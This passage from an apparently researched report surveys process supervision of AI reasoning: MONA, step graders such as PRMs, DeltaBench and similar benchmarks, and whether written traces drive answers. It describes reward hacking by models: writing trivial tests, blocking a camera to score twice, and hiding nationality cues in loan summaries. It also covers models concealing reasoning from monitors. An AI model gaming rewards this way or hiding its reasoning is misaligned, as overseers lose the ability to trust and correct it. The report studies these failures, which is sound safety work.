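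The figures are invented, but Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with a Gemini model. Ordinary training raised the measured reward, but the model learned to write trivial tests, and its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. Both methods used the same feedback on every action, so step-level feedback alone didn't stop the model from writing trivial tests. The results differed because ordinary training also rewarded the test-writing for how the code later scored, and MONA didn't.

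This result depended on the rater scoring good tests slightly higher. In a podcast interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, agreed that if trivial and thorough tests had earned equal marks, nothing in MONA would have favoured either. The rater was a language model instructed to mark only correctness, but Lindner thought it also gave some credit for coverage. He considered this realistic, since a person who can't evaluate tests fully may still find trivial ones odd.

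The clearest numbers come from a toy problem in which an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole, where a camera watches and ends the episode. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then scoring twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original team's released data. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the job properly in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and did the job properly in 99.9%. But the MONA overseer's forecasts came from a policy that already behaved as intended, so the experiment shows only what MONA does with an excellent overseer.

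Heath replaced that overseer with trained classifiers. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath attributes the failure to too little training. This also makes the absence of cheating weak evidence, because an agent that can barely do the task has had little chance to discover how to cheat.

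### Why approval must not depend on results

Approval works as a safeguard only if it isn't based on the action's real consequences. That rules out Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, which Farquhar and colleagues list among the methods to avoid. In the loan task, they tried having a frozen model decide on each rewritten application and rewarding the agent according to the result. The agent quickly learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model acted on it.

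Step value measures how much a step improves the chance of a good result. Developers usually want this in mathematics with a known answer. But when the measured result can be manipulated, a step that prepares the manipulation has a high value. The developer then needs a judgement of whether the step makes sense, made without knowing how much it will improve the measured result.

Results can still influence the overseer's approval through forecasts. If the overseer relied on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality in a summary and predict a high reward without mentioning that it would be undeserved, and the overseer would then approve the summary. Farquhar and colleagues think it will often be best for the overseer to judge an action's usefulness personally, which limits the agent to plans whose merits the overseer can see.

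### The trace before an approved action

In MONA, a step ends when the environment responds or a reward arrives. If a reasoning model writes 30,000 tokens before it sends an email, all of them belong to one step, but the overseer may see only the email. Training then strengthens whatever in the trace led to an email that the overseer approved, so within the response this is outcome supervision, with the overseer's approval as the outcome.

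Byrnes (2023) made this point in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, before reasoning models existed. He was analysing a version of the idea put forward by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. In this version, an AI could brainstorm unseen for five hours and then propose an email, and this would still count as process-based supervision as long as the AI had no contact with the outside world during those hours. The key condition is that training never uses the real-world consequences of the AI's proposals. Byrnes had first assumed that the method must limit hidden thinking, but a long exchange with Karnofsky convinced him that it did not.

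Byrnes agreed that the method solves the problem it addresses. An AI that gains money or influence through its actions gets no training reward for it, so it doesn't learn from that success to seek more. But it still learns to make each proposal look good, and he expected its explanations to turn gradually into manipulation wherever auditors couldn't check the facts. In the mathematical analysis in *MONA*, the agent likewise has an incentive to influence its immediate approval.

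Byrnes was more worried about goals that training doesn't directly reward. Predicting what an auditor will like requires some expectations about the future, and an AI that plans well enough to produce good proposals might come to care about that future. It could then use an approved action as the first step in a plan of its own. If the AI did very little hidden thinking, he would worry less about this, but he would also doubt that it could do much useful work. A reasoning model gets much of its ability from the kind of extended thinking that concerns him.

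A developer could try to apply MONA inside the trace by having an overseer approve each passage and letting no reward flow back from the answer. But the developer would again have to cut up the trace and judge half-finished ideas, and the model would lose the answer reward that teaches it to recover from mistakes. In the interview with Filan, Lindner called the study of these problems in reasoning models "super early days". He suggested that odd wording early in a trace could itself be a multi-step trick if it helps secure a reward at the end. Rewarding each step for looking good might remove the odd wording but leave a hidden version of the trick, as in the loan task.

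### Grading a finished proof

DeepSeek dropped PRMs while developing R1. It later returned to grading reasoning, but only after the model had written it up. It trained DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, to write proofs. Rewarding final answers is little help for proofs, because many theorems have no final number to compare.

A finished proof is much easier to grade than a trace. The failed attempts are gone, and every remaining line should be true or follow from earlier lines. If a false step supports the conclusion, it won't be retracted later in the text. The assumption behind the first-error rule is therefore reasonable for proofs, although it fits traces badly.

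DeepSeek first trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0. Human experts scored the first training examples. A verifier could give a bad proof the right score while listing a fault that wasn't there, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. With this check included in training, the rated quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before.

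The verifier's score then became the reward for a model that writes proofs. After each proof, the model also had to assess its own work in the verifier's format. Roughly three-quarters of the reward depended on the proof and one-quarter on the self-assessment. A model that submitted a worthless proof and accurately described its faults could earn about a quarter of the full reward, while one that called the same proof perfect earned nothing. The best strategy was to find and fix the faults before submitting.

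Given many attempts and revisions, DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition where the top human score was 90. This is strong evidence that grading finished proofs can train a model to reason well in mathematics without grading the search for them.

The verifier judges the steps of the proof, which is process supervision of the proof but outcome supervision of the trace that led to it. A proof is a far more demanding outcome than a number, so a lucky guess no longer earns full marks. However, grading the proof reveals nothing about what else the model considered along the way.

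The approach also depends on the text containing the evidence needed to check it. A mathematician can confirm a proof without knowing how the author found it. But if a literature review reports that a search found no further trials of iron supplements, that claim may be false even though nothing in the review looks wrong. The grader would need a record of the model's searches, and so would have to check its actions as well as its text.

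### What the checks cost

Every check takes computing power. LogicTrack adds a translation, a judgement about the premises and a solver run to each step, and repeats them when a step fails. For its most intensive proof searches, DeepSeek began with 64 candidate proofs per problem and verified each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 verifications before the first revision. The extra computation is easier to justify for an important proof than for an everyday question.

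Giving a checker enough context may take even more work. Byrnes imagines an AI designing an airplane that proposes asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers the steel in its bolts. The question might be crucial or pointless, and an auditor can't tell without understanding much of the design. Because the AI is optimizing only for the auditor's approval, the auditor would have to pick the one question that advances the project out of thousands that sound just as sensible. At the extreme, the auditor would have to redo much of the work to audit it well.

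In a forum discussion of *MONA*, a defender of the method gave a more encouraging example. Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu. The overseer can see the history, so it should then approve going back and clicking on the booking link. The agent would waste a little time but still finish. The defender also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action and grouping up to a hundred clicks into one step. This answers Byrnes for routine tasks, where the history is short and easy to follow, but it helps much less with the airplane.

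Longer steps require fewer checks, but more can go wrong between checks. In the interview with Filan, Lindner advised choosing the longest step in which the model couldn't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For a research task, the overseer might review the approach after an hour instead of the result after a day. Steps could be longer with a better overseer, but would have to be shorter if the model were more capable.

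MONA can also prevent a model from learning good strategies that people don't understand. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it beforehand. But people can often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had themselves, so approval need not limit a model to human performance. Farquhar and colleagues proved a modest version of this, that an agent will do at least as well as an expert if the approval it receives correctly reflects how well the expert would do after each action.

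Even so, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the risks it addresses were still limited and it would lower the measured reward. In the forum discussion, someone asked why companies weren't already using the method if it worked, and the defender also pointed to the lower reward. In another exchange, a participant doubted that laboratories would give anything up to protect against problems they couldn't see. Once such problems became visible, a developer might find it easier to correct them directly.

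### The pull back into one response

LogicTrack shows that a successful outside check can quickly become training data for a model that works without it. Hu and colleagues trained three small models on about 6,000 solutions from their system. Many of these solutions included a rejected step, a special marker for going back, and the corrected continuation. The trained models could then produce the marker and revise their work within one response, without a solver.

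For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose to 68.1%, from 56.8% for the original model with the solver. But a measure that weights each right answer by its share of verified steps fell from 47.2% to 39.2%. The other two models showed the same pattern. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from training on similar problems, since the training and test problems were drawn largely from the same collections. Still, a developer who cares mainly about answers would give up some verified reasoning and choose the single response, which is more accurate and needs no solver.

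Around the time of OpenAI's early reasoning models, two people on a forum debated whether developers should resist this pull. One wanted to build systems out of many calls to plain language models, without using reinforcement learning to train them to solve hard problems. This person argued that such training rewards planning and strategy, and may teach a model to hide information in its reasoning. The other replied that the realistic alternative to a reasoning model was a larger model that did more of its thinking internally. For example, a large model might learn to answer arithmetic questions at once, while a small one can answer them only by writing out its working. The small model's working probably reflects how it gets the answer, and people can test this by altering the text.

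The defender and the critic of reasoning models both thought that a system of many calls was safer than a single opaque model, and both expected plain models in such systems to be weaker than reasoning models. They disagreed about whether to compare systems of equal ability. The defender did so, and preferred the system with more of its work in readable text. The critic thought staying below a dangerous level of ability came first, and so counted the weakness of plain models as an advantage.

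As the critic pointed out, splitting a task into calls and training the model inside each call are separate choices. A developer can split a task into many calls and still use a powerful reasoning model for each one. Each call then contains an unchecked search, and the developer has boundaries between calls but not the simpler models that made this design attractive to the critic. Smaller subtasks leave less room for hidden work in each call, but they add calls and remove context that both the model and its checker may need.

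## Can people and models grade long reasoning reliably?

All four views depend at some point on a human or machine grader that can tell good reasoning from bad. How well a grader can do this depends first on the text it is given. A reasoning model writes thousands of words without numbering its steps, so someone has to decide where each step begins and ends. Outside graders may get only a summary of the reasoning.

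### Where one step ends and the next begins

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a step. *TRACES* (2026) lists four ways to divide a trace: at every token or sentence, at a delimiter such as a blank line, at special markers or changes in the model's uncertainty, or by asking a language model to do it.

Reasoning traces are usually split at blank lines because a program can find them easily, and this works fairly well. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), 82% of the pieces between blank lines contained a single kind of mental process. In 100 of the traces, splitting at every sentence instead raised that share from 73% to 89%, but also raised the number of pieces per trace from 112 to 182.

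A blank line can fall in the middle of a step, however. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model writes "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" and puts the equation in the next paragraph. The first piece makes no claim and the second lacks its explanation, so a grader can do little with either alone. They had a language model divide example traces by meaning, starting a new piece wherever the purpose changed, for instance from solving for a variable to checking the answer. They then trained their model to mark such pieces as it wrote. Yang and colleagues replaced every line break in their traces with a space, then also had a language model divide the traces by meaning.

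*ATTNPO* (2026) splits reasoning into pieces at certain phrases. "First" and "Therefore" can start a new piece only after a blank line, but "Wait" can start one anywhere, because the method is meant to find and penalise redundant checking.

How a trace is divided affects its grade. Suppose someone divides the trace about multiples of 3 and 5 into two sections, the first attempt (Steps 1 to 3) and the correction (Steps 4 and 5). If one mistake makes a whole section wrong, the correct counts in Step 1 are graded as wrong too. The number of pieces also affects the overall score when a developer multiplies the scores of the pieces. If a PRM gives every piece 0.95, a trace in 16 pieces scores 0.44, while the same trace in 156 pieces scores 0.0003. Yet *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have done little to validate any method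 of dividing traces.

### What outside graders can see

Commercial services may summarise or hide a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. A summary can leave out both a mistake and its correction, so nobody can use it to grade the steps. Researchers who run an open-weight model see all of its reasoning, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) notes.

Researchers who study the strongest models often ask for a step-by-step solution and grade that. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, told three leading models to number their steps and put one logical operation in each. Such a solution is written for a reader, so it is probably easier to grade than a raw trace. The best evidence about grading raw traces is older.

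### DeltaBench: finding mistakes in raw traces

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a test built from 1,236 traces. The traces came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of the problems, 562 were in mathematics, 373 in programming, 154 in physics, chemistry or biology, and 147 in general reasoning.

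The average trace had about 4,400 tokens and 157 pieces between blank lines. That is a lot to label one by one, so GPT-4 grouped the pieces into sections, each covering one subtask, with an average of 16 per trace. Annotators with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then answered four questions about each section:

- Does it introduce a new approach?
- Does it help to reach the right answer?
- Does it contain a mistake, and if so, where does the mistake begin and how should it read?
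- Does it reflect on earlier work, and is the reflection correct?

Three annotators and two reviewers worked on each trace, at a cost of about $15 per trace.

On average, 27% of the reasoning was useless (20% for R1 and 30% for QwQ). In about 68% of the sampled traces that contained reflection, the reflection never led to the right answer. In mathematics, the most common mistakes were faulty inferences (25%), misunderstandings of the problem (16%) and wrong calculations (15%).

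DeltaBench can't show how often reasoning goes wrong in general, because the team chose traces likely to contain mistakes. Automatic checks before that selection give a rough error rate for the answers, about 28% in mathematics and around 40% in each of the other fields.

The team then used PRMs and general language models, which they called critics, to find the sections with mistakes. They calculated F1 for each trace and averaged the scores.

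| Grader | Kind | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | critic | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | critic | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | critic, reasoning model | 28.4 |
| o1-preview | critic, reasoning model | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 26.4 |

GPT-4-turbo found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. The PRMs' results depend heavily on the cut-off for counting a section as wrong, which He and colleagues normally set at one standard deviation below the average score. With a different cut-off, the smaller Qwen PRM reached 46.5, higher than GPT-4-turbo, though they think this overstates its ability.

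R1 averaged 83.5 on ProcessBench, where solutions have about seven steps, and 28.4 on raw traces. The two scores are not directly comparable, but the drop suggests that skill at grading short solutions carries over poorly to them. This is a reason for caution about using outcome-trained models as judges. The critics' scores also fell as traces got longer. R1 was even worse at judging its own traces, with an F1 about a third lower than on other models' traces.

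These graders date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores show how hard the task was for them but are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

### Harder problems and planted mistakes

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested graders on shorter texts in *PRMBench*. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o plant faults in them, such as redundant steps, circular arguments and missing conditions. The 6,216 test cases average 13.4 steps. In early 2025, the best model, a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, scored 68.8, and people scored 83.8. The human score comes from three volunteers who graded 450 cases. Each volunteer covered three of the nine categories, so the score doesn't measure whether people agree with each other.

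The gap between people and the best PRM, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model, was widest on redundancy, where people scored 80.2 and the model scored 50.4. Training a PRM to recognise correct steps gives it little basis for marking down a step that is true but unnecessary. Retraining has since brought small gains, such as a rise from 65.5 to 67.0 for a 7-billion-parameter PRM in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). The test, PRMBench, is built from PRM800K, which also complicates comparisons. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excluded every model trained on that dataset from its PRMBench results.

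The labels can be wrong about a dead end, as one published PRMBench example shows. A model has to simplify a product of sines but uses the formula for a sum of sines. It makes a calculation error, notes that this work doesn't help, returns to the product and gives the right answer, 1/8. All eight steps from the detour to the answer are labeled wrong, although the formula is a true identity and the model was right to abandon it. A grader that accepted the recovery would therefore score lower on this example.

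Mistakes that models make naturally on hard problems are a better test. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps and marked a step wrong if it contained or relied on a mistake. When graders had to find the first mistake, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 37.3, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench by the same measure. R1 scored 45.4 and GPT-5 scored 69.7. When graders had to judge every step, GPT-5 scored 85.8 and the Qwen PRM scored 35.5. The weaker graders mostly failed by approving nearly every step.

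Yeadon and colleagues extended the comparison to September 2026. Their eight graders read 237 solutions to 79 difficult physics questions and judged whether each contained a false step. Balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing, was 84% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 80% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 53% to 64% for the other six. Locating the mistake was much harder, and on average the graders identified the exact first false step in only 26% of the flawed solutions.

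They did slightly worse when they saw one step at a time with the later steps hidden, as a PRM does. Average balanced accuracy fell from 64% to 61%, and exact location from 26% to 20%. Some of that loss comes from having to judge every step, which gives a grader more chances to raise a false alarm.

Telling the graders the right answer raised average balanced accuracy to 80%, but the improvement in catching mistakes came from solutions with wrong answers, where a grader only has to compare two answers. In 24 solutions, the answer was right but a step was false. The graders caught about 52% of these when they weren't told the answer and 44% when they were, a difference that could be due to chance. A test that supplies the answer can therefore make a grader look much better at checking reasoning than it is.

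Those 24 unsound solutions make up 16% of the solutions with right answers, but the argument for the answer failed in only two of them. In eight, the model made the false claim while exploring or corrected it later. In the rest, the false claim was a side remark or a slip that did not affect the result.

### How well people do it

Few studies examine how people grade long reasoning, and they measure different things. In DeltaBench, agreement between annotators was 0.74 on whether a section contained a mistake and 0.67 on whether it was useful, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Those are good figures, but the annotators only had to judge sections that GPT-4 had already marked out.

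People agree much less about where a mistake begins than about whether there is one. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators each graded 18 numbered solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained a mistake, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Allowing a difference of one step raised this to 64%. Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement. The team settled on a rule that trying an approach and dropping it is not a mistake, but making a false claim along the way is.

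Records of agents at work are longer and even harder to grade. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students in computer science looked for the step that caused an agent to fail. Pairs of students chose the same step in 40% of comparisons, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38%. These records contain actions as well as reasoning, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often people would agree about a raw reasoning trace.

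Grading also takes a lot of time. Pandit and colleagues' annotators and reviewers spent more than 500 hours on 200 solutions, or about two and a half hours per solution. DeltaBench reports a cost per trace but no time. Reading one of its traces once at ordinary speed, without checking anything, would take about 15 minutes. The failed searches in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 65,100 tokens, which would take over three hours to read at the same speed. *SearchAuditor* treats unaided reading as too slow, so Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed where the mistakes might be, and one person then checked each proposal. This saves time, but a person who starts from a model's suggestions may overlook mistakes the model missed.

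Practice doesn't necessarily make people better at judging reasoning traces. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), people read traces and predicted whether the final response would be safe. Those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, and agreed with one another less. One participant spent more than an hour on the examples without finding a consistent strategy. The study tested prediction rather than finding mistakes, and how many mistakes people miss in a long raw trace remains largely unmeasured.

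### Graders that reason before they score

An ordinary PRM reads a step and immediately outputs a score. Newer graders first write out their reasoning about the step, which lets them use more computation on difficult steps and lets people read that reasoning.

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first asked existing reasoning models to check solutions. Changing a few words in the instructions moved F1 by up to three or four points. Some models solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

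ThinkPRM is a grader trained on checks that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote of solutions from PRM800K. A check was kept only if it followed the required format, wasn't too long, and gave every step the same verdict as the human labellers. A thousand of these checks, containing about 8,000 verdicts, were enough to train the grader. On ProcessBench, it scored up to eight points higher than ordinary process reward models trained on roughly a hundred times as many labels. It also did better than them on physics and programming problems, though all its training examples were mathematical.

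*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a second kind of check, which is to run code. The grader reasons about a step in words, writes a short Python program to test it, reads the program's output and then answers yes or no. The training labels come from rollouts. A step counts as right if the success rate after it is at least 80% of the rate before it, so if half of the rollouts succeed before a step, at least 40% must succeed after it.

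The team also asked a language model to judge the same steps, and discarded any solution if the two sets of labels disagreed on any step. This removed about half the solutions and left 23,000 training examples. The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 60.0 for a version trained on the same data to answer without reasoning. Averaging eight separate checks raised the score to 80.5, above the 78.3 scored by Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM.

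Those are large gains for a small model, but QwQ-32B scored 83.7 without any training as a grader. The extra checks also require more computation. When computation was limited, generating more solutions and taking a majority vote worked better than using the same amount of computation on GenPRM.

Xiong and colleagues trained their grader by reinforcement learning. The grader received a reward of 1 when its verdict on a step matched the rollout label, and 0 otherwise. With one labelling method, 70% of the labels were "correct", so the grader could score well by approving almost every step. The team had to balance the training examples to prevent this.

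### Who grades the grader?

When a grader reasons, its own reasoning also needs checking. Khalifa and colleagues show ThinkPRM checking a solution to a problem about cutting a small cube from the corner of a block. ThinkPRM accepts the first step. At the second, it writes "Wait a minute, is this accurate?", describes the block, tries another approach and returns to its original view. It has broken down its task and backtracked within one response, and nobody has graded the steps of that check.

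Training doesn't grade the reasoning in these checks either. Khalifa and colleagues select checks by their verdicts, and Xiong and colleagues reward verdicts, so both methods are outcome supervision of the grader. A check with poor reasoning can still match the labels on a flawless solution by approving every step, and Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious checks may remain in their data. DeepSeek trained another model to confirm the faults that its proof verifier listed, but that model's reasoning isn't graded either.

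An experiment by Yeadon and colleagues shows that this is a practical problem. They gave seven graders solutions with wrong answers and told them that the wrong answers were correct. The share of solutions the graders flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. In 177 cases, a grader found the exact mistake when it was given no answer. In 98 of those cases, it passed the solution when it was given the false answer. Strong graders were no less susceptible. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions with no answer and 19% with the false one.

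The reverse also happened. When the team gave graders a false answer alongside a sound solution, the graders often flagged the solution, and 83% of these new objections were to a step in the middle rather than to the conclusion. Someone who read only the objection would have thought the grader had found a flaw in the argument.

Developers can avoid an endless chain of graders checking graders if they can test a grader's verdicts without relying on another grader's opinion. One easy test, which Yeadon and colleagues used, is to swap the answer and keep the reasoning the same. If the verdict changes, the grader is relying on the answer.

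Planted mistakes give a more direct measure, because whoever plants a mistake knows where it is and can count how often a grader misses it. But the planting has to be reliable. People who reviewed a tenth of PRMBench approved just over 92% of the changes, and the example with the sines shows how a planted detour can produce doubtful labels. Planted mistakes may also differ from the ones models make.

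Labels from several people make it possible to test graders on natural mistakes, but the results are less conclusive when the labelers disagree. Graders without the answer located the mistake 26% of the time overall, and 38% of the time on the 19 flawed solutions where physicists, a pair of debating models and the final adjudicator all agreed on which step was wrong. Some of the graders' apparent failures may therefore reflect uncertain labels, though clear mistakes may also be easier to find.

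Formal checks depend least on anyone's judgement. The result from a logic solver, such as the one in LogicTrack, doesn't depend on how convincing a step sounds, although a model still has to translate the step. Running a program, as GenPRM does, gives similar evidence, but only about what the program tests. Running code also adds little to GenPRM's score. With eight checks per step, the full method scored 80.5, and the same grader scored 79.3 when it skipped the code and used only its written reasoning.

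## Do the written steps produce the answer?

If a grader correctly passes every step of a trace, the written reasoning is sound, but the model may not have used it to reach its answer. An audit depends on the model having used it. A PRM can still help choose among finished solutions when the model didn't use the written steps, because it can rely on any feature of the text that tends to accompany right answers.

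### Why long computations must pass through the text

Korbak and colleagues give an architectural reason to expect that models use what they write. Most language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use the output of the layers below it, for the current token and earlier ones, but not the output of the layers above. After the top layer finishes, the model writes a token, which enters the bottom layer for the next round. Results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the written tokens.

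The number of layers therefore limits how many operations a model can do in sequence before it writes a token. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer does one operation, and a task needs 600 operations that each depend on the one before. The model needs at least ten passes through its layers, and the tokens it writes between passes have to carry the intermediate results. A longer prompt doesn't help, because it gives each layer more to process in parallel without adding layers.

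This argument shows that the tokens in a long computation must carry information, but the information need not be what a grader takes the words to mean. A model could in principle use a private code of the kind that Anwar and colleagues tried to prevent. The argument also doesn't show that the text contains all the relevant reasoning. Any reasoning that fits within one pass can go unwritten, and a tendency to agree with the user may need very little computation. Finally, the argument doesn't apply to easy tasks. A large model can probably count the multiples of 3 and 5 without writing anything, so its architecture doesn't guarantee that the 41 came from Step 5.

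The limit is also rising. OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models can compute for longer before each token, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*), meaning that it runs its layers repeatedly before writing each token. If the 60-layer model ran its layers four times per token, it could do 240 operations in a row and would need three rounds for the task instead of ten. Sufficiently long tasks would still have to pass through the text, but there would be fewer of them.

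### Resampling single sentences

Experiments can test whether a particular step mattered. *Thought Anchors* (2025) did this for traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The researchers cut a trace just before a sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning, and compared the final answers with those the model reached when the original sentence stayed in place. The sentence's counterfactual importance is the difference between the two sets of answers, measured as a KL divergence:

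importance = Σ q(a) log(q(a) / p(a))

The sum runs over the possible answers a. Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a with the original sentence, and q(a) is the share with a replacement. If p and q are the same for every answer, the importance is zero. If the original sentence leads to 41 in 80% of continuations and to 47 in the rest, and replacing it changes the split to 50/50, the importance is about 0.22. Unlike step value, which counts only changes in the chance of a right answer, this measure also counts shifts from one wrong answer to another.

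Sentences that made a plan or managed uncertainty, such as by backtracking, had more influence than sentences that calculated something or recalled a fact. The same pattern appeared in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Accuracy also rose and fell sharply at a few turning points in each trace.

In one example, the model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially works toward 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit needs only three, and the right answer is 19. Partway through, the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching 19 rises sharply. Someone grading steps for correctness could at best mark this proposal neutral, because it makes no true or false claim, even though it affected the answer more than any calculation did.

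A low importance score is harder to interpret, because it may mean only that the model can replace the sentence. If resampling removes the sentence that counts 33 multiples of 3, the model will probably count them again a line later and still reach 41. The original trace may still have used the 33. Resampling can therefore show that a step mattered, but not that it went unused. A sentence's position may also affect its score, since an early sentence has more text after it to influence.

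*Thought Anchors* also used a measure that stops the model after a sentence and forces it to answer at once. This avoids the problem of later repairs, but it undervalues plans, because a model forced to answer right after proposing the conversion would not yet have done the arithmetic that makes the proposal useful.

### Training on traces from the wrong maze

A more radical test is to train a model on steps that have nothing to do with the problem. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) did this with mazes, where a program can check every line of a trace. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps an open list of squares to explore and a closed list of squares it has already explored. For each square it records g, the distance travelled from the start, and h, an estimate of the distance to the goal.

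In one version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on 50,000 mazes on 30-by-30 grids, with the search written out in structured English. A line might record that the model is adding square (4,7) to the open list, with its two costs. For comparison, they trained another model on only the mazes and finished paths. They also trained models on swapped traces, in which each maze came with the search record of a different maze, followed by the correct path for the original maze.

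*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports that accuracy stayed high when the training traces were all correct or all swapped, and dipped only when the data mixed the two. The paper suggests that the models benefited from a consistent pattern in the data rather than from what the steps meant. A step grader would reject a swapped trace almost from its first line because the squares and walls belong to another maze, even though the final path could be perfect. Models trained only on correct traces also sometimes wrote invalid ones.

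The strongest alternative explanation is that these models had no reason to use the trace. Training on swapped data teaches a model that the search record is irrelevant to the maze it has to solve, so it must find the path some other way, perhaps while writing it out square by square. Mixed data would still be confusing under this explanation, because the model couldn't tell in advance which kind of trace it was about to write. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write steps that don't matter, but not that reasoning models have learned this, since their training reinforces traces they wrote themselves that ended in right answers.

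*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* anticipates this reply and argues that if a reward depends only on the answer, there is little reason to expect the trace to become more valid. But a trace can be useful without being valid. Answer rewards favour whatever text helps the model, and Gandhi and colleagues found that examples with wrong answers taught a model useful habits as well as examples with correct answers did. This is the more troubling possibility for step grading, because the model would depend on its text while a grader misjudged why the text helped.

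### Steps that no longer do any work

A step can also start out useful and later stop helping. Suppose that early in training a model solves 40% of a set of problems if it answers directly and 90% if it checks its work first. Rewarding correct answers then strengthens the habit of checking. Later the model gets better and solves 95% of the problems with or without the check. Checking no longer affects the expected reward, so training doesn't push the model to stop. With a method like DeepSeek's, every token in a correct response gets the same positive score, so the check still receives credit whenever it appears in one. AI safety researchers call such leftover steps vestigial reasoning.

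A penalty on length would eventually remove the check that doesn't affect the answer. It would also discourage steps that help a reader more than they help the model. OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length among the pressures that could make traces less informative.

Grading steps for correctness can't detect vestigial ones, because a check can be flawless without contributing to the answer. Step value is better at detecting them, because a check scores zero if the chance of success is 95% both before and after it. A similar test is to delete the check and let the model continue, but this has the same weakness as resampling, since the model may redo the work elsewhere.

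It is unclear how often training produces written steps that the model doesn't use to reach its answer. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes a case in which such steps are less likely, where the internal computation needed to write the rewarded text also produces a right answer. In one of the paper's test tasks, the model follows a series of coin flips and reports the final state. A model that writes down the state after each flip and then reads off the last entry has little need for a separate hidden calculation.

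### What models can do without a trace

Besides vestigial steps, which are text without computation behind it, graders face a growing problem with computation that the model never writes down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), which OpenAI published in November, examined how much a model can do when it isn't allowed to write a trace and how far it can control what a trace contains. Both properties bear on both problems, and the study calls them imperfect proxies for monitorability.

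The ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning rises as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text before any training in reasoning. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Developers of base models aim to lower this number, so the loss of visible reasoning may be a side effect of ordinary progress. Draganover gathered evidence for the same strong correlation and called on all the leading laboratories to publish their figures.

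Pachocki and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a trace. OpenAI is nevertheless quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's increased control over its traces. These statements are compatible because they concern different proxies. But OpenAI also reports in the Astra system card that the two changes are correlated. The blog post *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* doubts that the new architecture has so little to do with the loss of monitorability.

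With reasoning switched off, Astra can do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. Some of these tasks require an immediate number, so the model can't write out its working in the answer either. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks a model can complete without a reasoning trace may have become about ten times longer, measured by the time a person would need.

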